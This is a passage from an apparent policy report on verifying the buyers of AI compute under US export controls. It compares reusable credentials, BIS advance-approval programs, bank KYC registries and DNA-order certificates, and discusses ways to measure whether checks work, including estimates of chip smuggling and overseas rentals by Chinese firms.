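2. The seller checked the signature and status that day, and screened the names itself.
3. The seller made its own inquiries about quantity, use, location and, for a data center, its other customers.
4. Nobody at the seller knew of a reason to doubt the credential.
5. The seller kept the records and can hand them to BIS.

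A seller that met these conditions would not be penalized for errors in the issuer's findings on identity or ownership, but it would still be liable for what it should have found out about the deal. The safe harbor would, however, make sellers less curious, because a seller that is protected as long as it knows nothing has little reason to look at news coverage of its customers. The fourth condition is also hard to enforce because investigators have to show what someone knew or had been sent.

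Another option is to make the issuer pay for its mistakes. The issuer is in the best position to prevent them, but this could make credentials expensive. Suppose an issuer has 300 customers, of which 1 percent are front companies, and it misses 30 percent of those. It then has about 0.9 undetected front companies among its customers. If each one led to a $10 million claim every year, the issuer would have to charge every customer $30,000 a year just to cover the claims. The largest cloud customers could easily afford that, but a start-up that rents 300 chips might prefer to send its documents to each of four sellers instead of buying a credential.

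Issuers would try to limit their liability. The guidelines for extended validation certificates have traditionally let a certificate authority cap its liability at $2,000 for each customer or relying party per certificate. A seller facing a $70 million penalty would recover almost nothing under a cap like that. Without a cap, an issuer with a few million dollars in assets would go bankrupt after its first big mistake, and sellers would be no better off. An issuer that knowingly signs a false credential is a separate case, because the EAR already prohibits making false statements to BIS and helping others violate the rules.

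An issuer's promise to pay could be more believable if insurance backed it. An insurer would want to see how the issuer works before covering it, and could charge a careless one more. However, insurers often can't or won't pay government fines, and they commonly exclude deliberate fraud. They would also have almost no record of past losses to base prices on. One bad procedure at a large issuer could produce dozens of claims in the same month, and insurers much prefer claims that are unrelated. Insurance seems more useful for covering legal fees and the income a data center loses when it has to cut off a tenant.

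The conditional safe harbor, combined with some liability for careless issuers, is probably the most useful of these options. It only works if someone keeps such issuers off the approved list.

### Accrediting issuers when customers pay them

The simplest arrangement is for the customer to pay the issuer, as companies pay for website certificates and LEIs. But this gives the issuer a reason to approve customers it should refuse. An issuer that charges $5,000 a year may lose that income by refusing a customer, or $100,000 a year if the customer belongs to a group with 20 subsidiaries. If it approves a front company, it loses something only if someone finds out. Honest customers make the problem worse because they prefer the issuer that asks for the fewest documents.

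Research on pollution audits provides good evidence that this incentive matters and that it can change. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a random group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

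Compute sellers could copy most of the experiment's changes. Customers would pay a fixed fee into a fund before the check began, and the fund would assign each of them an accredited issuer. Customers couldn't choose their issuer, and the issuer would earn the same whether it approved or refused them. The experiment tested these changes together, so we can't tell from it which one had the largest effect. Repeating a check is also less reliable for ownership than for smoke. A second inspector can measure the smoke from the same chimney again with a new instrument, but a second issuer that receives the same forged share register may well believe it too.

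Someone also has to decide which issuers get accredited. Cloud companies know the customers and could set up an accrediting body quickly, but they earn money when a customer passes a check, so they have much the same conflict of interest as the issuers. BIS officials have the opposite bias, because they may take the blame for a bad approval and gain nothing when a legitimate sale goes ahead a month earlier. BIS is also short of staff for supervision. An independent accreditor approved by BIS, with published standards and its own budget for repeated checks, would avoid the worst of these problems. It would need the power to inspect foreign issuers' files, which some governments may refuse.

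The accreditor must also be able to drop an issuer without punishing all its customers. If it suddenly dropped an issuer with 300 customers, sellers would have to treat honest companies as unverified, so the accreditor might hesitate. It could reject new credentials from the issuer immediately but accept existing ones until they expire, which takes at most 90 days under the design for the Toronto start-up. Customers could find another issuer in the meantime. For a stolen key or deliberate fraud, 90 days is too long, so sellers would have to check the affected customers themselves before shipping anything more.

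## What earlier shared checks and advance approvals achieved

Sellers in other trades have shared customer checks, and BIS has approved some buyers in advance so that sellers could skip the license application. A few of these schemes have lasted, but others closed within a few years or never opened.

### Data centers approved in advance

Since 2007 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has run the Validated End-User (VEU) program, which lets foreign companies that pass a US government review receive certain goods without a license for each shipment. The program covered companies in China and India, including the Chinese factories of the South Korean chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix. In October 2024 BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened it to data centers. A year earlier, American companies had begun to need licenses to ship advanced chips to parts of the Middle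 East and Central Asia, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*.

The review went much further than a seller's own check. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* lists the information an applicant might have to provide, including its current and potential customers, its dealings with anyone on US restricted-party lists, its network design, and its plans for cybersecurity and building access. The data center's government had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe. The US Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State then decided whether to approve the application.

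An approved data center would have had to report every six months on which chips it held, how it used them, who its customers were, and what those customers did with the compute. It might also have had to let in American inspectors and limit how much compute it rented to companies of concern. It could have moved chips only to another of its own approved sites.

These reports could have filled a gap that Note 3 leaves open. BIS would have received customer lists from every approved data center, so it could have noticed one tenant renting from three of them, which a seller that asks only one data center about its tenants can't see. But with six months between reports, a large tenant could have finished a training run before the next one.

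In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule split the data center approvals into two kinds, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could get one approval for sites in most of the world, but could put no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside those 19 countries, and no more than 7 percent in any one other country. Other companies could apply country by country, with a ceiling that rose to about 5.06 billion TPP, or roughly 320,000 H100s, by the end of 2027.

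BIS doesn't appear to have approved any data centers under either version. An approval would have been easy to see, because BIS planned to name each approved data center and its locations in the EAR, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The program had little time to work. Less than four months after it opened, a new administration took office, which announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. After that, a data center in Malaysia had no reason to go through a four-department review, because its suppliers generally didn't need a license.

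The November 2026 rule removed the data center program together with the Diffusion Rule. When BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule in 2025, it said the rule burdened American companies and treated friendly countries as second-class. Neither complaint is evidence that advance approval fails, and the data center program predated the Diffusion Rule, so BIS could have kept it. Instead, BIS abolished the program on the day it began requiring licenses for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries, just when operators there would have had the most use for it. Pandan's suppliers now have to apply for licenses, and a new server maker can't rely on an approval that Pandan already has.

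Even the approvals that companies received could be short-lived. BIS took three companies off the general VEU list in December 2024 (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*). Samsung and SK Hynix had both spent billions of dollars on their factories in China. In August 2025, BIS announced that the approvals for those factories would end that December, and it later replaced them with permission granted one year at a time.

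### The approved buyers in the United Arab Emirates

Four months before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) abolished the data center program, it created a lighter one for the UAE alone. Since July 2026, UAE government agencies and ten named companies have been able to receive advanced chips without a license. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) ties the change to an AI cooperation framework that the two governments agreed in May 2025. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) lists the companies. Two are Emirati, the AI company G42 and its subsidiary Core42. The other eight are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, whose subsidiaries are also covered.

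| | Data center program, 2024 | UAE list, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Four departments | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser |
| What they consider | Customers, security plans, compliance record, the host government's assurances | US interests, including the company's compliance abilities and record |
| Regular reports | Chips, use and customers, every six months | None in the list's own terms |
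| Approvals | Apparently none | UAE government agencies and ten companies |

The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on a request, which probably appeals to companies waiting for chips to fill their data centers. Diplomacy seems to have mattered at least as much as vetting. G42 used to work with the Chinese company Huawei, but agreed to use American technology instead as part of a $1.5 billion investment by Microsoft, according to Silicon. Its approval and Core42's expire automatically on April 6, 2027, unless the Bureau of Industry and Security gives notice otherwise. By then, the two must have become American companies or apply again through the ordinary process, according to the Federal Register.

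The list replaces only some of a seller's checks. A company's approval doesn't override the controls in Part 744 of the EAR, which include § 744.24. A seller can ship chips to Core42 without the license otherwise required for the UAE, but it still has to ask who Core42's tenants are. In effect, BIS checks the buyer once for all sellers and leaves each seller to ask about the buyer's customers every time.

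A public list of names also doesn't protect a seller from an impostor. Supplement No. 8 has a column for addresses to help sellers recognize the two Emirati companies, but in August 2026 both entries read "reserved". Someone could set up a company with a similar name and place an order. A signed credential would help because the buyer would have to prove it holds the approved company's key.

BIS expected the July rule to eliminate about 50 license applications a year, saving a total of 25 hours and $950. That estimate covers the whole rule, which also eases trade in satellites and oil equipment. It is small because BIS counts only the half hour it takes to fill in each form and leaves out the wait for an answer, which is what matters to a data center operator. Justifying advance approval for compute would require measuring that wait.

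### The chip designers that foundries can rely on

Foundries can't always tell what they are making. In 2024 a teardown of a Huawei AI processor revealed a chip made by TSMC, reportedly ordered by another Chinese company, Sophgo. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing any business with Huawei.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had told foundries to suspect that they needed a license if a chip had more than 50 billion transistors and came with high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use. When BIS wrote its foundry rule in January 2025, it admitted that this red flag wasn't enough. A chip with fewer transistors can still exceed the control threshold. The customer can also order a chip that looks harmless and have another company package it into something more powerful. And the foundry's contract may forbid it to study the design file, which wouldn't necessarily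 reveal the chip's performance anyway.

BIS presumes that advanced chips need a license, but a foundry can overcome that presumption by naming an approved designer. The foundry can then accept the designer's own account of what the chip can do. A foundry can also overcome the presumption if it or an approved packaging company confirms by physical measurement that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A foundry that relies on a designer's temporary "authorized" status must collect a standard know-your-customer form and report to BIS.

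The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) started with about 30 approved designers, and adding more has been slow. Designers originally had until April 13, 2026, to apply without losing their temporary status. A few days before that date, *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to December 31, partly because BIS needed more time to process applications. BIS expected the extension to bring 75 more requests for its opinion and 20 more approved designers. A designer that applies after the new deadline can count as authorized for only 180 days, so a slow decision could interrupt its production.

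The list suits this trade because only a handful of foundries make advanced chips, and the same designers order from them year after year. The approval also depends on the designer's honesty and competence, which change slowly. Compute customers are more numerous, and many are new. If BIS needed more than a year to approve a few dozen chip designers, it would struggle to approve every tenant of every foreign data center, although it could probably manage a list of issuers.

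There is little public evidence on whether the list has stopped any disguised chips. The list is still in use, which shows that foundries can work with it and may also show that listed companies such as Nvidia and Apple have no reason to complain.

### Banks' shared registries

Banks have spent more than a decade trying to avoid repeating each other's customer checks. Their usual solution is a KYC utility, a shared service that collects a customer's documents once and passes them to every bank that needs them.

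SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, opened its KYC Registry in 2014. Banks hold accounts with one another to move money across borders, and each has to check the others. A bank with 200 partners might have to answer 200 questionnaires. In the Registry, it fills in one standard set of answers and uploads the documents. SWIFT checks that the file is complete and up to date, and the bank chooses who may see it. A bank that reads the file still decides for itself whether to do business with the bank that filed it. More than 5,000 institutions had joined within about five years.

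SWIFT had an unusual advantage because every bank that fills in a file also reads other banks' files, which gives each bank two reasons to join. The members already used SWIFT's network, and uploading a file was free. In the compute trade, only data center operators and cloud providers are in a similar position, since they buy servers from several makers and must check the tenants they rent to. A registry of data center operators would therefore be easier to start than a registry of tenants.

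Six Nordic banks tried to do the same for corporate customers. Danske Bank, DNB, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank founded Invidem in 2019 to collect and verify information about large and medium-sized companies in their region. They decided to close it in 2022, even though they shared many customers, had plenty of money, and came from countries with good company registers.

The obstacle was probably agreeing on what to ask customers. Four countries had their own versions of the EU's money-laundering rules, and each bank had its own view of which customers were risky. Danske Bank and Swedbank were also dealing with money-laundering scandals in their Baltic branches and subsidiaries, and a bank under investigation has good reason to ask for more than a common standard requires. If each bank added its own questions to the shared file, a customer of all six would still have to answer six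 sets of questions.

In Singapore, the central bank and large banks planned a shared utility for checking corporate customers but dropped it in 2018 because it would have cost more than it saved. A small country has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of such a system, although files seem easier to share in a small country with a few large banks.

Singapore later tried a narrower scheme. Since April 2024, six large banks have been able to warn each other through a platform called COSMIC about customers that show several signs of serious financial crime, such as shell companies or payments linked to weapons proliferation. Parliament passed a law to permit this because banks normally have to keep customer information confidential. A bank that receives a warning still has to assess the customer itself. COSMIC costs less than a full utility because banks share information only about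 suspicious customers. Compute providers could share refusals in a similar way, giving the reason for each refusal without triggering an automatic ban.

India took a more forceful approach. It opened a central KYC registry for individuals in 2016 and extended it to companies in 2021. When a bank, insurer or other financial firm takes on a customer, it must upload the customer's record within ten days. The customer receives a 14-digit number, which the next firm must use to fetch the record instead of asking for the same documents. The registry now holds around a billion records.

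Since 2024, India's rules have also required the registry to notify every firm that has dealt with a customer when another firm reports new information about that customer. This goes further than a status list, which firms have to check themselves. The weak point is the quality of the records. A firm may ask the customer for documents again if the record is incomplete or out of date, or if it needs more to judge the risk, and a firm that doubts the record will do so. In February 2025 the finance minister announced an overhaul of the registry.

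India has shown that a government can get almost everyone into a shared system by making participation compulsory. But a firm that uploads a record only because it must has little reason to take care over it, since other firms get the benefit. A compute registry would have the same problem if it only required every cloud provider to upload its customer files. A credential issuer that customers and sellers can hold to account would have more reason to check customers carefully.

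### Credentials for buyers of DNA

Companies that make DNA to order also sell something that can be useful or dangerous. They compare the sequence in each order with those of dangerous viruses and toxins, and look more closely at the customer if they find a match. A laboratory that legitimately studies one of these viruses is therefore flagged with every order, at every company.

SecureDNA, a nonprofit that offers free screening software, designed exemption certificates to solve this. The certificate works much like the compute credential:

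1. The researcher asks an authorized person at her institution, such as its biosafety officer, for an exemption. The request lists the organisms she works with and the address for deliveries.
2. That person signs a digital certificate.
3. She sends the certificate with her order, together with a code from a security device registered to her.
4. The screening system lets the listed sequences through, but still flags any others that are dangerous.

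The choice of issuer is the best part of this design. A biosafety officer knows the laboratory, can inspect it in person, and doesn't depend on the researcher for income. Compute has no obvious equivalent. A university could vouch for its own research groups, but nobody in a similar position could vouch for an 18-month-old GPU cloud in Singapore. For DNA, the delivery address also helps protect against misuse, since a thief with a copied certificate would have to collect the package from the laboratory. A compute tenant can log in from anywhere, so the compute credential has to rely more on keys.

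The certificate also specifies what the customer may buy, which a compute credential shouldn't try to do. This works for DNA because the danger lies mostly in having the sequence at all. A laboratory with permission to hold a virus gains little extra ability to do harm from its tenth order. With compute, the risk grows with the amount, which a credential can't track.

In 2025, Alan Sherman and colleagues examined the security of SecureDNA's software, including the steps for handling exemptions. They found that SecureDNA's servers couldn't reliably verify who was contacting them, although the system was supposed to authenticate both sides. In some circumstances, an attacker could have used this flaw to get around the limits that protect the secret database of dangerous sequences. SecureDNA fixed the flaw in a later version.

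This was a test of the software and its cryptography. It couldn't show how often a biosafety officer would sign a certificate for the wrong person, and the certificates seem to have been in everyday use too briefly to show this either.

### What the lasting schemes have in common

The schemes that lasted agreed early on a common set of questions. SWIFT's members fill in one standard file, and Indian firms upload records in one format. Compute sellers have no such standard, because BIS requires "sufficient information" about a data center's customer checks but hasn't published a form for it. BIS already has a customer form for foundries, and a similar one for data centers would be an easy first step. It would give every server maker the same initial answers, though a server maker could still ask Pandan further questions.

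They also gave the recipient a clear legal position. India's rules require a firm to use the shared record, and BIS's lists remove a license requirement or a presumption. SWIFT's Registry needed no special permission because it supplies only evidence, and each bank remains responsible for its own decision. A compute registry could start the same way under current law. It would save sellers the work of collecting documents, but sellers would still have to examine the documents.

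Repeat customers matter because a shared system has costs that don't shrink when few people use it. Suppose an issuer spends $2.4 million a year on staff, software and audits, plus $2,000 on each customer, and that every check a seller avoids saves $2,000. These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the result is:

| Customers | Issuer's yearly cost per customer | Avoided checks per customer needed to break even |
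|---|---|---|
| 300 | $10,000 | 5 |
| 1,200 | $4,000 | 2 |

With 300 customers, the issuer would just cover its costs on the Toronto start-up, which has five checks a year. It would lose $8,000 on a customer that rents from one cloud and never expands. Before the Singapore utility opened, a similar calculation appears to have shown that it would not cover its costs.

The government can withdraw its approvals, so companies would be more willing to invest in a compute credential if it stayed useful without BIS's approval, for instance because lenders and insurers also accepted it.

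None of these schemes has published good evidence that it catches more dishonest customers than separate checks do. SWIFT and India can cite the number of members and records, and BIS the number of applications it expects to save. A front company that joined with well-forged documents would still be included in the membership count.

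## Measuring whether customer checks on compute work

Compute checks could easily produce the same kind of statistics. BIS might report that data centers had checked 50,000 tenants, and nobody would know whether the checks had found a single hidden owner. A regulator therefore needs to measure separately whether companies do the checks, whether the checks catch the right customers, and whether restricted-country companies end up with less compute.

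| Question | Data needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Do companies do the checks? | Customer files with dates, evidence and decisions | Providers, data centers and chip sellers |
| Do the checks catch the right customers? | Orders from test customers with a known hidden owner | Whoever runs the tests |
| Do restricted-country companies get less compute? | How much they rent, buy and smuggle, before and after | Clouds have their bills and customs offices their trade records, but nobody has the total |

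A good result on one of these doesn't guarantee a good result on the others. The FATF reported in 2022 that about half the countries it had assessed had adequate rules for finding companies' real owners, but that only 9 percent were applying them effectively.

The records that chip sellers must now keep under Note 3 make it easier to find out whether data centers do the checks. BIS could request a random sample of 200 of these files and count how many trace every tenant's ownership to its ultimate owners, which would estimate the share for all files to within about seven percentage points. BIS would first have to define a complete file. The 2024 draft rule also lacked a clear definition, and i2Coalition complained that it set insufficient standards for a compliant program.

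### The shell-company experiment

The best test of customer checks so far looked at firms that set up companies for other people. Political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as 21 fictitious customers and sent 7,456 emails to 3,771 of these firms in 180 countries, according to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*. Every email asked for a company whose owner would stay anonymous. International standards require these firms to establish who the owner is, so a firm failed if it offered to go ahead without proof of identity.

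*Global Shell Games* reported that in 48 percent of the replies, firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22 percent they didn't ask for any identity document.

The team also varied the wording of the emails at random, which let them see what made firms more or less careful. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014), in *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency*, and BYU News describe these effects:

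| What the email contained | What firms did |
|---|---|
| A reference to international law | No significant change |
| An offer to pay extra | Followed the rules less often |
| Signs of corruption | Replied less often, and followed the rules less often |
| Signs of terrorist financing | Were less willing to keep the owner anonymous |
| A mention of the IRS, the US tax agency | Were less willing to keep the owner anonymous |

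Firms took more care when an email named an agency that could punish them, but not when it cited the rules. EGAP concludes that compliance seems to depend on how closely governments watch these firms. *Anonymous shell companies*, a study of 1,639 firms in 176 countries by Allred, Findley and colleagues, found that firms in OECD countries, which are mostly rich democracies, followed the rules less often than firms in developing countries. A regulator that tested compute providers only in Southeast Asia could therefore miss the worst ones.

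The researchers exchanged emails with firms but never bought a company, so a firm that seemed willing might still have asked for a passport before taking the money. A firm that didn't reply may have been suspicious or just busy. The experiment measured whether firms asked for documents, but not whether they would have noticed a false one. For a follow-up, the researchers planned to form real shell companies and have them apply for accounts at thousands of banks, which is closer to what a test of compute providers would need.

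### Test purchases on compute providers

American officials already send teenagers into shops to see whether they can buy tobacco. BIS, or a contractor working for it, could test compute providers in a similar way:

1. It gets legal authority for the tests, and permission from the host government for tests abroad.
2. It forms real companies with genuine register entries and gives some of them a hidden owner in a restricted country.
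3. It assigns the companies to providers at random and has each one ask for compute.
4. It records what the provider asks for, what it finds and what it decides, and cancels before the rental starts.
5. It tells the provider about the test afterward and explains what the provider missed.

The companies should differ in how hard the owner is to find. One might have a Chinese parent that anyone can look up in the Singapore register, while another might have the same parent hidden behind a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. If providers catch nearly all of the easy cases but few of the hard ones, they are checking registers without tracing ownership any further.

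Some of the test companies should be harmless, such as a Singapore company with a Chinese-born founder and no restricted owner, to measure how often providers turn away honest customers. Otherwise, a provider could get a perfect score by refusing everyone who looked foreign.

The test needs enough orders to estimate the catch rate precisely. If providers catch 80 of 100 companies with hidden owners, the true catch rate is probably within about eight points of 80 percent. With only 20 orders, the margin is about 18 points, too wide to tell a good system from a mediocre one. BIS could publish a rate for a whole group of providers after a hundred orders, but two or three orders per provider would be too few to rank them reliably.

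Even a well-run test would probably overstate the catch rate. The test companies would be new and have few staff, which should make a provider suspicious whoever owns them. A real front company may have paying customers and several years of accounts. Giving a test company a hidden owner would also be difficult, because BIS would need either a cooperative company with a real Chinese parent or the legal power to use fabricated documents.

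If sellers start to accept reusable credentials, BIS should test the issuers more often than the sellers, since every seller inherits an issuer's mistake.

### Disputes over anti-money-laundering results

Banks have checked customers for decades, but the evidence on what the checks achieve is poor. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that governments seized less than 1 percent of the criminal money moving through the financial system. In 2020 Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, put the effect on criminal finances at about 0.1 percent and calculated that compliance cost more than a hundred times what governments recovered.

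Supporters of the rules can fairly object to judging them by the share of criminal money seized. Nobody knows how much criminal money there is, and seizures don't count the criminals whom the checks deterred. If checks deterred half of all money launderers, seizures might fall. Refused compute orders would be similarly hard to interpret, because a drop could mean that front companies had given up or had become harder to spot.

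Banks and officials also disagree about how useful banks' suspicious-activity reports are. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, police and prosecutors followed up with banks on a median of 4 percent of the reports. But investigators can search the reports without contacting the bank, so that figure probably understates how often they use them.

Even the total time banks spend collecting customers' identification is disputed. FinCEN assumed in 2024 that banks opened about four million accounts a year and needed two minutes for each, or about 133,000 hours in total. The American Bankers Association replied that FinCEN had dramatically underestimated the number of accounts because it based its figure on low-cost accounts at only 35 institutions (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

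Compute regulators could avoid some of these arguments by collecting figures before the checks start to have an effect, so that they have something to compare later figures with.

### Sixteen hits and two hundred false alarms

A check can be quite accurate and still be wrong about most of the customers it flags. Suppose a cloud provider has 10,000 customers, 20 of whom secretly act for a company from a restricted country. Its check catches 80 percent of those 20 and wrongly flags 2 percent of honest customers.

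| | Act for a restricted company | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 200 | 216 |
| Passed | 4 | 9,780 | 9,784 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Only 16 of the 216 flagged customers, or about 7 percent, are acting for someone else. There are so many honest customers that even a small error rate produces more false alarms than correct flags. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would shut out 200 honest customers.

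The flag is still useful. A customer has a 1 in 500 chance of being a front before the check and about a 1 in 14 chance after being flagged, which is a good reason to ask more questions.

Suppose the provider then examines the 216 customers again, using different evidence but with the same accuracy. It would confirm about 13 fronts and wrongly accuse only four honest customers. But it would now miss seven of the original 20 fronts instead of four. The provider has to choose between missing more fronts and accusing more honest customers.

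Checking fewer customers may work better. If 500 of the 10,000 customers rent enough chips to matter, and 15 of the 20 fronts are among them, the same check would catch 12 fronts and raise about 10 false alarms, so more than half of the customers it flagged would be fronts. The other five fronts would go unchecked. That may be acceptable for export controls if each rents only a few chips, but not for a rule against hackers.

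Low base rates also make audits less informative. If an auditor reinvestigated a random 1,000 of the 9,784 customers who passed, the sample would have a 65 percent chance of including none of the four remaining fronts. The provider could then advertise a clean audit even though its check misses one front in five. Test purchases measure the catch rate much better because the tester decides how many fronts there are.

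### When reuse saves money

The price of a check also matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a full check costs $1,500, a credential costs $2,500 to issue, and each provider spends $200 to accept it.

| Providers | Separate checks | One credential |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,500 | $2,700 |
| 2 | $3,000 | $2,900 |
| 3 | $4,500 | $3,100 |
| 5 | $7,500 | $3,500 |

The credential is slightly cheaper from the second provider on, but this result is sensitive to the assumptions. If $600 of the $1,500 pays for questions about the order, which every provider has to ask anyway, accepting a credential costs $800 and the customer needs four providers before reuse saves money. Renewals every 90 days or a shortage of customers would also add to the cost. If the issuer spends $10,000 per customer, as in the earlier example with 300 customers, each customer would need eight providers before reuse saves money.

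Estimates of what customer checks would cost are uncertain. The Commerce Department's lowest total for its 2024 draft rule, divided among the 25 core providers, comes to about $10,800 each a year, enough for seven full checks at $1,500. Its highest, divided among 1,837 companies, comes to about $93,500 each, enough for 62. A cloud provider with 10,000 foreign customers could not run full checks on all of them with either budget, though collecting names and addresses automatically would be much cheaper.

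Large buyers may have too few suppliers to gain much from a verified credential. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI rented its compute in 2026 mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic got most of its compute from Google and Amazon, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. On the illustrative figures, a credential would save $1,400 across OpenAI's three main suppliers and $100 across Anthropic's two, which is negligible on contracts worth billions.

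Long contracts further reduce the number of checks. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new compute for five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). A provider with such a customer rarely does a first check, and most of the useful work is monitoring the customer afterward for new owners and growing use.

Reusing a credential should save the most for smaller customers that buy from several sellers, like the Toronto start-up, and for tenants whose data centers buy servers from many makers. No good public count exists of how many suppliers such companies have, so an issuer should find out before it sets a price.

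### How many chips smugglers take to China

A regulator also needs to know how much compute companies from restricted countries get despite the rules. Researchers usually count it in H100-equivalents, which measure each chip's 8-bit speed relative to an H100's.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers moved about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median, which Epoch AI reached by combining two estimates, would be about a third of China's total compute.

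Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips by first adding up those in indictments and news investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It discounted the total for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000. The result depends heavily on the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10 and 80 percent, with a median of 25. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled H100s, the true number is 125,000 at an 80 percent detection rate and a million at 10 percent. Epoch AI based the 25 percent figure partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, because no one has measured the rate for chips.

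The other estimate starts with the sellers inside China. Epoch AI multiplied the probable number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. It then added chips that never reach the open market, which gave a median of about 700,000 chips.

The two estimates overlap a good deal, which is encouraging, but they rely on some of the same news reports. Epoch AI also borrowed much of its vendor model from earlier work by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which put smuggling in 2024 at about 140,000 chips. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese marketplaces, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but called this data patchy and probably unreliable.

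ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds its own simulation for 2025 to the CNAS figure for 2024, for a total of about 452,000 H100-equivalents. News of the Super Micro charges raised its median for 2025 by 30 percent, from 240,000 to 312,000. This increase reflected new information about chips that had already crossed the border, not additional shipments.

Trade records are a more independent test. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but a regulator could track this gap each year without waiting for an indictment.

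Studying buyers can also help show whether checks work. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used Chinese government records and company data to identify three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach users in China, including direct purchases by universities and research institutes.

### How much Chinese companies rent abroad

Rentals are probably larger than smuggling and even harder to count. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely (range 600,000 to 1.8 million). It assigned a range of sizes to each known or reported cluster, including one that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, and applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered clusters.

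In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated upper and lower bounds. She started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip companies had sold since 2022. She then subtracted chips sold to China, chips sold to buyers that don't rent out compute, and chips used by American AI labs. That left about 9 million for rent, which is the most that Chinese companies could be renting. Her lower bound, based on news reports of deals, is 670,000, and she thinks the true number is probably close to the lower bound.

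| | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled through 2025, Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Smuggled through 2025, ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Rented, ChinaTalk | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Rented, King | Near 670,000 | 670,000 to 9 million |

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents of compute in total, so rentals would make up more than a third of that. A separate ChinaTalk analysis, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, also produced an estimate of 2.8 million, though its author admits that both numbers could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

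Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other inside the data center, so the engineers' distance from it matters little. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, about 45 times the new threshold.

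All these estimates describe the period before the November 2026 rule, so they could serve as a baseline, but they are too rough to show whether the rule works. If rentals fell by 30 percent in a year, which would be a considerable success, ChinaTalk's median would drop from 1.03 million to about 720,000. That is still well inside its original range, so an outside researcher could not tell that rentals had fallen.

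The cloud companies could provide much better estimates. ChinaTalk asked all four major American clouds what share of their compute served Chinese companies, and none would say. Some operators must already be calculating a similar figure to stay within Nvidia's limit on Chinese tenants. BIS could ask every provider to report the total TPP it rents to companies from restricted countries each quarter. That would reveal little about any one customer and replace most of the guesswork, at least for providers that know who their customers are.

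### Where the customers go instead

A fall in rentals would not prove that Chinese companies have less compute, because they may get it elsewhere. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China in about three months after the United States restricted Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025. Epoch AI thinks the restriction increased the incentive to smuggle. National Law Review describes an earlier shift of the same kind, from buying chips to renting them in Southeast Asia.

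A regulator has to count all the channels together. Suppose the new rule makes Chinese companies give up 300,000 rented H100-equivalents, and they replace 100,000 with smuggled chips, 80,000 with Chinese-made ones and 60,000 with rentals in the United States, which § 744.24 doesn't cover. Their net loss is only 60,000, a fifth of the amount in the canceled contracts.

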